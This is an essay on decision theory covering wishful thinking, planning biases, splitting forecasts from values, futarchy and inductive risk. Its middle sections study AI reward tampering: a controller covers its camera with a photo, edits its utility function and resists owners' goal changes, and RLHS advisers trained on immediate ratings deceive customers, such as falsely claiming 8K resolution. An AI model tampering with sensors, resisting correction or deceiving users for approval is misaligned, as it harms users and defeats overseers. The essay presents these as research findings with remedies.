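The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed in 2005 that people choose their beliefs partly for comfort. Expecting good things is enjoyable now, but false expectations lead to worse decisions later. Mayraz applies the model to a farmer who, if she had no stake in the price, would expect it to be μ₀, with a standard deviation of σ. She settles on a belief with mean μ₁ instead. Let κ be what she earns for each extra pound on the price, α the scale of the accuracy bonus, and η the weight she gives to anticipation as opposed to actual earnings. Leaving out terms that don't depend on μ₁, she maximises

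ηκμ₁ − (1 − η) × α(μ₁ − μ₀)²/(2σ²).

The first term is the pleasure of expecting a high price and the second is the bonus she can expect to lose. Setting the derivative to zero gives

μ₁ − μ₀ = η/(1 − η) × κσ²/α.

In this model, if she cares about anticipation at all, she is always better off deceiving herself a little, because a tiny error does almost no harm. But doubling the accuracy bonus should halve the bias. Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5, which should have cut the gap between farmers and bakers by four-fifths. Instead, the gap rose from £298 to £645, an increase that could be due to chance. The data are inconsistent with the predicted fall, but not with a model in which the bias shrinks only slightly.

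Mayraz prefers a rule in which nobody weighs costs and benefits. If p(s) is the probability a person would give to state s if she had no stake in it, and f(s) is her payoff there, she actually believes

q(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψf(s)),

where ψ is positive for optimists, negative for pessimists and zero for realists. For the farmer, this raises the expected price by ψκσ², whatever the accuracy bonus.

Suppose the rule applied to the reservoir operator's forecast for each action, with ψ at 0.01 and a flood scored at −100:

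| | Hold | Release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted flood risk | 10% | 2% | |
| Score | 80 | 87 | Release |
| Flood risk after wishful thinking | 1.5% | 0.3% | |
| Score after wishful thinking | 97 | 92 | Hold |

If she scored a flood at 0 instead, she would estimate the risk from holding at 3.9% and score holding at 96. Under this rule, lowering her score for a flood raises her score for holding.

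### Shocks and losses

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, looked for the same bias in people who were afraid. In their first experiment, a striped patch flashed for 150 milliseconds and participants said whether it tilted left or right. In some trials a right tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock, and in others a left tilt did. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and they earned more by answering correctly. Someone who wants to feel safe will tend to report the harmless tilt, which makes her less accurate when the patch tilts in the dangerous direction.

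Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and used other visual tasks:

| Task | Participants | Threat | Drop in accuracy for threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted patch | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| One tilted patch | 221 | Loss of money | 16.5 points |
| Eight tilted patches in a row | 426 | Loss of money | 4.3 points |
| Mostly red or mostly blue dots | 407 | Loss of money | 8.5 points |

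Accuracy across all participants averaged 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. The drop was larger in all four experiments when the pattern was harder to read.

Engelmann and colleagues also raised the payment for a correct answer by factors of 20 to 200. People took longer and reported concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments they became neither more accurate nor less wishful. In the dot task, by contrast, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among those who sometimes counted, a higher payment reduced wishful thinking. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias.

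These results count against Brunnermeier and Parker's trade-off, but they don't fit Mayraz's rule well either. Both formulas make the bias proportional to the stakes. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the drop in accuracy grew by only about 2.7 points, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. If so, an organisation that wants realistic forecasts should pay for better evidence before paying bonuses for accuracy.

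### How well does the evidence hold up?

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate Mayraz's result in 2022 and instead found a tendency towards pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues recount that other laboratory studies had found wishful thinking in one task out of three, or not at all. A 2007 meta-analysis found that people's predictions lean towards what they want but that their stated probabilities do not.

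Most of those experiments offered people gains, so Engelmann and colleagues ran a fifth experiment, in which 600 people faced the same possible earnings described either as losses from £16 or as gains from nothing. The bias was about 14 points with losses, but with gains people were about 5 points *more* accurate when the pattern meant that they would get nothing. Some of them may have been hedging, since people who bet on the bad news still win something if it is true, and the reversal was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving. There is therefore fairly good support for wishful thinking about threats when the evidence is ambiguous, but not for a general tendency to expect gains.

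The evidence for explanations of the bias is mixed too. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, attributed both optimism and pessimism to arousal that people misread when they judge probabilities. In 2016, De Molière and Harris could not reproduce the effect of stakes on judged likelihood, and their meta-analysis favoured no effect. In 2024, Melnikoff and Strohminger proposed that people treat the difference between how an event feels and how they expected it to feel as a hidden piece of evidence, so that wishful updating can obey Bayes' rule. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reanalysed Melnikoff and Strohminger's data. The findings of the first three experiments held when Borghi and Shankar put back participants who had failed attention checks. They found no data for the fourth experiment and could reproduce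 the fifth only in part. Their reanalysis tested the calculations, not whether new participants would behave the same way.

A person's wishes can also distort other people's forecasts. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, calls the earlier evidence for wishful thinking weak but the evidence for wishful betting, in which people bet more heavily on events they want, strong. In two laboratory market experiments, traders mistook heavy bets for a sign of good information and became more optimistic. Trading made the bias worse, although one might have expected it to average out the errors.

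### Risk and benefit

People's opinion of a technology can affect both steps at once. The psychologists Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in 2000 that people who were told a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks as lower, even though they had learned nothing about the risks. Likewise, people who were told the risks were low tended to rate the benefits as higher. The link between the two ratings was stronger when people had to answer quickly. The researchers concluded that people derive both ratings from a general feeling of liking or disliking the technology.

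An inverse link between ratings of risk and benefit can be accurate, since a well-run industry may be both safer and more useful than a badly run one. But when one feeling produces both ratings, multiplying probabilities by scores counts that feeling twice. A council that dislikes a dam would then overestimate both the chance of a failure and the harm it would do.

### Planners that assume good luck

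Some planning algorithms introduce a similar bias through their mathematics. They replace the question "what should I do?" with "given that I succeeded, what did I probably do?" so that standard statistical inference can answer it. Sergey Levine described this approach in a 2018 tutorial.

The designer invents a yes-or-no event called success and makes it more likely after better outcomes. For the reservoir, its probability could be e^((U − 100)/100), which is 1 for a fine outcome, 0.74 for a shortage and 0.14 for a flood scored at −100. The chance of success after each action is then

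- Hold: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 91.4%
- Release: 0.68 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.74 + 0.02 × 0.14 = 90.5%

The planner favours holding, although holding has an expected utility of 80 and releasing has one of 87. Because it treats success as something it has observed, it infers the weather as well as its own action. If the operator held the water and succeeded, there was probably no heavy storm, and Bayes' rule gives a flood risk of only 1.5%. This matches the wishful operator's figure because conditioning on success multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/100), which is Mayraz's rule with ψ at 0.01.

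In a sequence of decisions, the same mistake can occur at every step. With rewards and values on a scale where the chance of success is proportional to e^reward, and without discounting, the planner scores an action as

r(s, a) + ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) × e^V(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where it should use the plain average Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′). If an action has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and otherwise leads to a state worth 0, the average is 0.1. The logarithmic formula gives 5.4, so the planner would give up a certain 5 for this lottery ticket.

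The logarithm is equal to the largest value of Σ Q × V − KL(Q ‖ P) over all possible forecasts Q, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the true forecast P. The planner therefore acts as if it could make good results more likely, with the divergence as a penalty. The standard fix is to hold the transition probabilities at P and let the inference change only the choice of actions. The divergence is then zero, and the planner again maximizes the average value under P, usually with an added bonus for randomness in its choice of actions. No fix is needed if each action has only one possible result, because the planner then has no other result to make more likely.

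### The delusion box

A planner with a perfect forecast can still choose badly if it scores its instrument readings instead of the state of the world. Suppose an automatic controller monitors the valley through a camera, which gives a reading from 0 for "under water" to 1 for "completely dry". The controller can get a high reading by operating the gates properly or by hanging a photograph of a dry valley in front of the lens.

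| Action | Predicted reading | Predicted state of the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Hang the photograph | 1.0 | Flooded |
| Work the gates | 0.9 | Dry |

A controller that scores predicted camera readings hangs the photograph, while one that scores predicted states of the valley operates the gates. Both forecast correctly, but the first evaluates the wrong thing, since the reading is a good guide to the valley only while nobody interferes with the camera.

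Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied an extreme version in 2011, for idealised learners with unlimited computing power. Their delusion box is a device that lets a learner replace its observations with any others. They argued that a learner would use the box if it was designed to maximise reward or to reach a goal defined by its observations. A learner designed only to predict its observations would also use the box, to make them easy to predict. The exception was a learner designed to seek knowledge, because it gains none from observations it has written itself.

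In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed defining utility over the learner's model of the world. The learner uses its experience to infer what state the world is in and how actions change it. It then scores the states in that model, so putting a photograph over the lens has no value unless it changes the valley.

The controller might also alter its evaluation function. Suppose it can edit its own software so that a flood scores 100 instead of 0. If it judges each future by the function it would have in that future, editing the software and neglecting the gates scores 100. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021) recommend that a system judge all futures by its current function. Editing the software and neglecting the gates then scores 0, because it leads to a flood, so the controller has no reason to make the edit.

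That remedy can create a problem when the owners want to change the function. If the town asks the controller to start protecting salmon, the controller can predict that it would then hold back less water for the town. Its current function rates that outcome as worse, so it would have a reason to resist the change. Everitt and colleagues discuss a variant that plans as if its current function will stay in place. Such a controller has no reason to prevent the change, and after the change it plans with the new function.

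Under Hibbard's approach, the controller still has to infer the state of the valley from the same camera, which is a harder problem. Suppose the risk of a flood is 10%, and an uncovered camera correctly distinguishes a dry valley from a flooded one 95% of the time. After a "dry" reading, Bayes' rule lowers the risk to 0.6%. If the photograph is in place, the reading would be "dry" either way, so the risk should stay at 10%. A model trained only on records from uncovered cameras may lower the risk to 0.6% in both cases. In those records, "the valley is dry" and "the picture shows a dry valley" were nearly always true together, so the model has little basis for learning which of them its owners care about. Records from covered cameras would help if they included someone's report of the actual valley. A second gauge would also help, but only until the controller learned to interfere with it.

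### Advice that changes the judge's forecast

An adviser can change what the judge expects without tampering with any instrument. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The set in the shop has a 10% chance of being suitable. If the adviser tells her this, she buys nothing and expects 0. If the adviser convinces her that the chance is 90%, she buys the set and expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but its true expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An adviser rewarded according to her rating at the end of the conversation therefore does better by misleading her.

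The judge underestimated the flood risk on her own, but here training rewards the adviser for creating a mistake and making it larger.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether training on immediate ratings produces such advisers. They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list, including features marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,800 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,500 gave a utility of 0.83.

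In training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the judges. It decided what to buy and selected the conversation it preferred from each pair. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice and used them to train smaller models with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly.

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. One trained adviser told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the shopping task with PPO, the final utility averaged −0.71. At least 71% of conversations must have ended in an unsuitable purchase, because no conversation can score below −1, yet most customers gave the top rating.

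### Judging with hindsight

Liang and colleagues' remedy, hindsight simulation, has a world model make the forecast instead of the judge. After the customer decides, the world model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the requirement, and the judge sees the result before comparing the conversations. The advice may still influence what the customer buys, as it should, but it can't influence the prediction of how a given purchase turns out, as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

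The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in the shopping task. The satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Judges' information | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Conversation and simulated outcome | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Conversation only | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Conversation and simulated outcome | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
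| Conversation and outcome simulated by a weaker model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together during training, although satisfaction ended lower than with immediate ratings. For the last row, the researchers used the adviser's own small model to simulate the outcomes. Its predictions were less accurate, but the adviser could not make them more optimistic through what it said, and most of the gain remained.

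The effects also appeared outside shopping. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a similar small model, only on the shopping task, then gave it a standard set of tests for made-up facts. Its average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The judge's comparison of two advisers can be wrong if she doesn't see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and she sees the present step and the next N, the difference she finds between the advisers is off by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, the error is at most 9 if she sees only the present step, about 3.1 if she also sees the next 10, and about 0.05 if she sees the next 50. They assume that the outcomes she sees are correct, so the bound covers only the error from stopping early.

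### What happened with real customers?

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, each of whom shopped with one of two advisers, both Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO. Participants could ask about the price or the feature they needed, and received answers the adviser had generated beforehand. They decided whether to buy and rated the adviser from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the adviser again, and buyers could return the item.

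| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returns | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers received almost the same first ratings, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest adviser. The first rating correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the honest adviser, but not among people who used the one trained on immediate ratings.

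In the human study, the misleading advice worked on people as well as on a language model playing a customer. But both advisers had learned from simulated judges, so the study doesn't show that real people's immediate ratings would have trained the same behaviour. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, since a product list states whether a television has 8K resolution. No such list exists for advice about a career or medical treatment, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulation.

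Hindsight simulation also lets the adviser exploit existing errors in the world model. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a brand will never break down, the adviser can steer every customer to that brand.

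## Can experts supply the forecasts while others supply the values?

An operator whose hopes distort her forecasts could leave the forecasting to someone with no stake in the result. Governments often divide decisions this way. For example, a hydrologist estimates how likely a flood is, and elected councillors decide how much a flood matters. The hydrologist knows more about rivers than the councillors do, but has no special authority over what the town should care about.

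### The Denver police bullets

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming it flattened on impact and so penetrated less, ricocheted less and stopped people more reliably. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused worse injuries. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts for support.

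Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman settled the dispute. Everyone was arguing about which bullet to buy, and so confused what a bullet should do with what each bullet does. Policy makers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts, and ballistics experts as poor policy makers. Hammond and Adelman divided the work differently:

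1. They found out from the policy makers which effects of a bullet mattered. These were its stopping effectiveness, the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders.
2. They asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each effect.
3. They gave the effects equal weights and combined the weights with the ratings.

If every rating runs from 0 to 100 and higher is better, the last step amounts to

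score of a bullet = w₁ × stopping + w₂ × freedom from injury + w₃ × safety of bystanders,

where the weights add up to 1. The experts supply the ratings, and the public or its representatives supply the weights. The table shows how this works with invented ratings.

| | Stopping | Freedom from injury | Safety of bystanders | Score, equal weights | Score, 80% on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
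| Standard bullet | 30 | 60 | 50 | 46.7 | 35.0 |
| Hollow-point A | 80 | 30 | 35 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Hollow-point B | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61.7 | 60.5 |

A police chief who cares mostly about stopping power prefers A, and someone who weights the three effects equally prefers B. But both prefer B to the standard bullet, because B is better on all three effects. In the real case, Hammond and Adelman likewise recommended a bullet that they judged more effective than the old one at stopping people and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It would have scored higher than the old bullet under any set of positive weights. The police and the city council both accepted it.

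The study is therefore good evidence that separating the questions can reveal an option both sides had overlooked, but weaker evidence that the method can settle a real conflict of values. If the only choices had been the standard bullet and A, the council would still have had to decide how much extra injury to accept for more stopping power, even with better ballistics data.

Equal weights are also not fully neutral, because their effect depends on the range each scale covers. Suppose the 100 points for freedom from injury cover risks of death from 10% to 50%, so that each percentage point of risk is worth 2.5 points. If the experts drop the deadliest bullets from the list and spread the 100 points over risks from 10% to 30%, each percentage point is worth 5 points. The experts have then doubled the importance of a death relative to the other effects without discussing it with anyone. People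 who supply weights therefore need to know the range of each scale.

The experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated. If stopping power, injury and harm to bystanders each get a third of the weight, harm counts for two-thirds of the score. That may be right, since suspects and bystanders are different people, but a councillor who meant to weigh stopping power and harm equally would have given harm too much weight.

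Many people find it hard to state their weights as numbers. Hammond usually asked a person to judge many cases, then fitted an equation to the judgements to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. In an early study, ten clinicians estimated patients' intelligence from inkblot tests. Equations fitted to their judgements of 39 patients predicted their judgements of 39 others with a median correlation of 0.85. The same technique can recover a councillor's values if she rates imaginary bullets whose effects are stated, so that her own beliefs about ballistics don't affect her ratings.

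### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators had a similar problem with chemicals that might cause cancer. By the early 1980s, critics feared that policy was distorting the science, and some wanted a separate organisation to do the scientific work. Congress ordered a study, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. It defines risk assessment as using facts to describe the health effects of exposure to a hazard. It defines risk management as weighing possible policies and choosing one, in light of the assessment and of economic, social and political concerns.

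A risk assessment has up to four steps. Assessors determine whether a chemical causes a disease, how the chance of disease depends on the dose, and how large a dose people receive. They then combine these findings into a description of the risk and its uncertainty.

The committee recommended that agencies keep assessment and management clearly distinct conceptually. It wanted agencies to publish written assessments that explained their assumptions, and to have independent scientists review the major ones. But it advised against moving the assessors to a separate organisation. The main difficulty was a lack of data, which a new organisation would not fix. Scientists had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances to see whether they could cause cancer. Separate assessors would also respond more slowly to what regulators needed, and the two groups had to be able to talk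 to each other. The committee compared arrangements at four agencies and found that none was clearly better than the others.

The committee also acknowledged that assessment itself involves policy choices. Suppose a tenth of laboratory animals develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and a million people receive a dose of 1 unit. If we assume for simplicity that people are as sensitive as the animals, the forecast still depends on how the risk falls with the dose:

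| Assumption about low doses | Risk at 1 unit | Cases among a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is proportional to the dose | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 0.001% | 10 |
| Doses below 5 units are harmless | 0% | 0 |

All three assumptions fit the result at 100 units. Even if the first is right, researchers would have to give about 3,000 animals the low dose to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one extra tumour. Without better evidence, an assessor who picks the first row is being cautious about health, and one who picks the last is being cautious about the cost of regulation.

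The committee proposed uniform guidelines that state in advance which assumption to use when the data do not settle the matter, but allow exceptions when a chemical has unusual evidence. The forecast still contains a value judgement, but the guidelines make it public and make it harder for an agency to pick whichever assumption gives the answer it wants for a particular chemical.

The US Environmental Protection Agency still follows principles that it credits to the Red Book. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) put those principles in a broader framework for making decisions. Its committee kept the four steps but asked for better technical analysis and for assessments that are more useful to the people choosing a policy. Levy (2009), in *An Overview of "Science and Decisions"*, describes risk assessment as a way of comparing options for managing a risk, "not as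 an end in itself".

This shift makes sense because a study of a chemical's dangers does not forecast what any particular action would cause. If regulators ban a solvent, factories may switch to one that is safer to breathe but catches fire more easily. The assessors won't study fires unless somebody tells them that a ban is being considered and that fires matter. The people who supply the values therefore have to help list the actions and outcomes before the forecasting starts, and they can do this without influencing the probabilities.

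### Futarchy

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2000) proposed applying this division to a whole government. Under his system, which he calls futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. Speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government adopts a policy if market prices indicate that it would raise welfare. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines both people's values and their information. He thinks it combines information badly and wants to replace only that part.

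*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* allows the welfare measure to go beyond economics and include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. It also calls for independent agencies to measure welfare, with enough duplication and monitoring to deter corruption.

The market needs two forecasts for each policy, one of welfare if the government adopts it and one if it does not. Hanson's *Futarchy* page suggests obtaining them with "called-off bets". Suppose a town is considering a levee and will measure its welfare in five years on a scale from 0 to 100. One contract pays £1 per point if the town builds the levee. If the town does not build it, the market cancels all trades in the contract and refunds the money. A second contract pays £1 per point if the town does not build the levee, and the market cancels those trades if it does.

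If the chance of building is q, and a trader buys the first contract at price x, her expected profit is

q × (E[welfare | build] − x).

A trader gains by buying when the price is below the welfare she expects if the town builds, and by selling when it is above. The chance that the town builds affects how much she can expect to earn, but not the price at which she breaks even. If traders are well informed, the two prices therefore settle near the two conditional forecasts.

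Those forecasts can be accurate and still give bad advice, because they have the same fault as the bottom row of the flood records. Suppose flood danger is equally likely to be high or low, and the levee would raise welfare by 10 points either way:

| | Welfare with the levee | Welfare without it |
|---|---|---|
| High danger | 55 | 45 |
| Low danger | 90 | 80 |

The council has a private survey of the danger. Traders expect the council to build the levee in 90% of high-danger cases and 10% of low-danger ones. The first contract then trades at 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 90 = £58.50 and the second at 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 80 = £76.50. The levee appears to leave the town 18 points worse off, because building it would suggest that the survey found high danger.

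The council could correct this by publishing the survey before trading starts. If the danger is high, the prices move to £55 and £45 and show the true benefit. The bias should also shrink if the prices determine the decision and everyone with relevant information can trade, since the decision then reveals nothing new. But traders who bid early may still expect the town to adopt a risky policy only if good news about it arrives later, in which case they will value the policy as if that news had already come.

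Randomised adoption is a more general fix. Suppose the town lets a lottery settle 5% of its decisions, half in favour of the policy and half against, and cancels all bets on the rest. The lottery is unrelated to the survey, so the contracts trade at £72.50 and £62.50, and the difference reflects the 10 points the levee would actually add. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that such a market can guarantee traders an incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of adoption.

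The lottery makes the town take the worse option in about 2.5% of its decisions. It also makes each contract count only 2.5% of the time, so a trader who corrects a mistaken price earns, on average, a fortieth of what she would earn if it always counted. The organisers can multiply the payments by 40, but traders could then lose 40 times as much on a single contract. A lottery may be acceptable for small grants, but few governments would use one to decide whether to go to war.

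Hanson's page supports the general idea with evidence that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. That is a good reason to trust markets with ordinary forecasts, but the traders in those markets did not have to separate the effects of a decision from the effects of the circumstances that led to it.

A 2025 trial by Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, came closer. Forecasters used play money to predict how much various projects would grow if they received grants, and Optimism funded those with the highest forecasts. A high forecast does not show that a grant would help, because the project might grow anyway.

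### Inductive risk

Philosophers have long disputed whether an expert can complete a forecast without relying on anyone's values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make ethical judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

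A short calculation shows how the standard depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, that is, when

p > A / (A + R).

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist needs to be more than 99% sure before accepting it. If it is four times as bad, 80% is enough. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

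Elliott explains the usual distinction between two roles for values. Values play a direct role when they serve as reasons to accept a claim, and an indirect role when they only influence how much evidence to demand. Defenders of the argument generally approve of the indirect role and reject the direct one as a form of wishful thinking.

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others, so that they supply only the forecast, as the two-step procedure requires. A single verdict would not serve everyone anyway, because people use the same finding for different purposes. If a batch of vaccine is 98% likely to be safe, that may be good enough for laboratory animals but not for children.

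Rudner had anticipated this reply. According to Henschen's *How Strong Is The Argument From Inductive Risk*, Rudner held that a scientist who assigns a probability also accepts a hypothesis, that the probability has that value. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 98% confident is a state of belief and doesn't require a further judgment about the number. This seems right for an ideal reasoner, who would update every probability as evidence arrived and never have to declare anything settled.

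Scientists have to make decisions before they can calculate a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued this in 2000, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. Over the years, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were hard to classify. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* describes weighing possible errors as part of "the very formulation of the evidence".

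Suppose 10 of 50 rats clearly have tumours and another 5 are borderline. The tumour rate is 20% if the pathologist counts the borderline cases as healthy and 30% if she counts them as cancerous. Scientists who receive only her final count cannot tell how much her choice changed the rate, however carefully they report their probabilities.

She could report both counts. But a study may involve many such choices, and ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions of the result, so scientists have to make some of the choices themselves. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas concludes that expert advisers should give up the ideal of value-free science, and she proposes a different ideal to protect the integrity of their reasoning. But Henschen thinks that the argument's supporters have not refuted Jeffrey, and *Epistemic Virtues* denies that Rudner's paper establishes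 the claim in its title.

Even if values are unavoidable in some of these choices, experts should not deliberately make their forecasts cautious. Suppose a hydrologist's best estimate is that holding the water carries a 10% risk of a flood, but she reports 13% because floods are terrible. With the operator's original scores, holding the water drops from 90 to 87 and releasing it stays at 89, so the council releases it, although by its own values it should have held it. The council's score for a flood already reflected how terrible floods are, and the hydrologist's adjustment counted that a second time.

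The hydrologist may instead have two river models that fit the records equally well, one giving a risk of 8% and the other 13%. Holding then scores 92 or 87, and the choice of model determines the decision. She should report both figures so that the council can pay for more measurements or decide which mistake it would rather risk. If the models gave 8% and 10%, holding would score highest with either, and she could choose between them without making the council's decision for it.

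## Where is there no clean line between forecast and evaluation?

Before a hydrologist can forecast anything, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome, and that choice already reflects what people care about.

Savage imagines someone going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If owning the suit is an outcome, it is worth more than the racket beside a lake and less inland, so utility is state-dependent. Savage answers that buying the suit is an act, and that the outcomes are experiences, such as swimming with friends or sitting on a beach with a useless racket while they swim. Swimming is then better than sitting with the racket wherever the picnic is held.

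A new description can also rescue choices that look inconsistent. The philosopher John Broome invented a man called Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. No scores for three outcomes can produce those choices. But Maurice says that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative was mountaineering, and not when it was Rome. If we split "home" into two outcomes, these scores fit everything he does:

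| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 1 |

Broome worries that anyone can do this. If an outcome can always include the options a person turned down, no set of choices between pairs is ever inconsistent, so requiring consistency rules nothing out. He suggests treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. We then have to judge which preferences are reasonable, as well as whether they are consistent. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports Bermúdez's objection that assessing people's rationality this way is circular, since we would already need to know which preferences are rational.

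James Dreier proposed a milder test, asking Maurice about a choice he could never face. If he would take "home, having turned down Rome" over mountaineering, he cares about what he turned down. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She needs to split "Rome" into two outcomes, instead of "home". She may fail Dreier's test, though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's.

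A more practical check is to settle the description first and then use it to predict a new choice. If Maurice is afraid of looking like a coward, he should stay at home when nobody will ever hear about the mountaineering offer, and if he goes mountaineering anyway, his explanation was wrong.

Descriptions of outcomes can be too coarse, but they can also be too fine and treat two wordings of the same outcome as different outcomes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened 600 lives. People tended to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance of no deaths, people tended to prefer the gamble. The forecasts are identical, so anyone who scores "200 saved" and "400 dead" differently can change her decision when only the wording changes.

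### Can an outcome include a broken promise?

Many people think that some acts are wrong even when they have good results. The two-step procedure scores only outcomes, but it can represent this view if an outcome includes everything that would be true if a person acted, such as the fact that she broke a promise. Philosophers use the term "consequentializing" for rewriting a moral theory about acts as a ranking of outcomes.

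Suppose we subtract 10 points for every broken promise, and Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. By this scoring he should break it, since that loses 10 points instead of 20, but most people think he shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the usual fix, which is to let Abe rank outcomes differently from a bystander because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. If he subtracts 30 points for breaking his own promise and 10 for each one someone else breaks, he should keep his. He should still break it to prevent four other broken promises, so a stricter rule needs a larger penalty. A town also could no longer give all its officials the same table of scores, because each official would subtract more for their own broken promises than for anyone else's.

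A general recipe for turning a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. Campbell Brown points out that this can't reproduce a theory on which every available act is wrong, because at least one outcome will have nothing ranked above it. Where the recipe works, the ranking matches the theory's verdicts because whoever wrote it copied them. It is in effect direct scoring, because nobody can score an outcome before knowing whether the act that leads to it is allowed.

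Someone could also do the reverse, defining respect for humanity as maximising the balance of pleasure over pain and presenting utilitarianism as a version of Kant's ethics. Being able to restate people's values in terms of outcomes is therefore weak evidence that those values were about outcomes in the first place.

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether we should translate a theory into consequentialist terms as a more important question than whether we can. Seth Lazar has a practical reason to do it. A rule against breaking promises doesn't settle whether Abe may do something with a 20% chance of breaking one. If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 30 points, the risk counts as a loss of 6, which he can weigh against the benefits. But the penalty is hard to choose. Abe should keep his promise in the case of Bert and Carl whether the penalty is 30 or 300, but the 20%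 risk counts as a loss of 6 points with the first and 60 with the second. His verdicts about cases without risk don't show which penalty is right, so he needs to make further judgements about risky ones.
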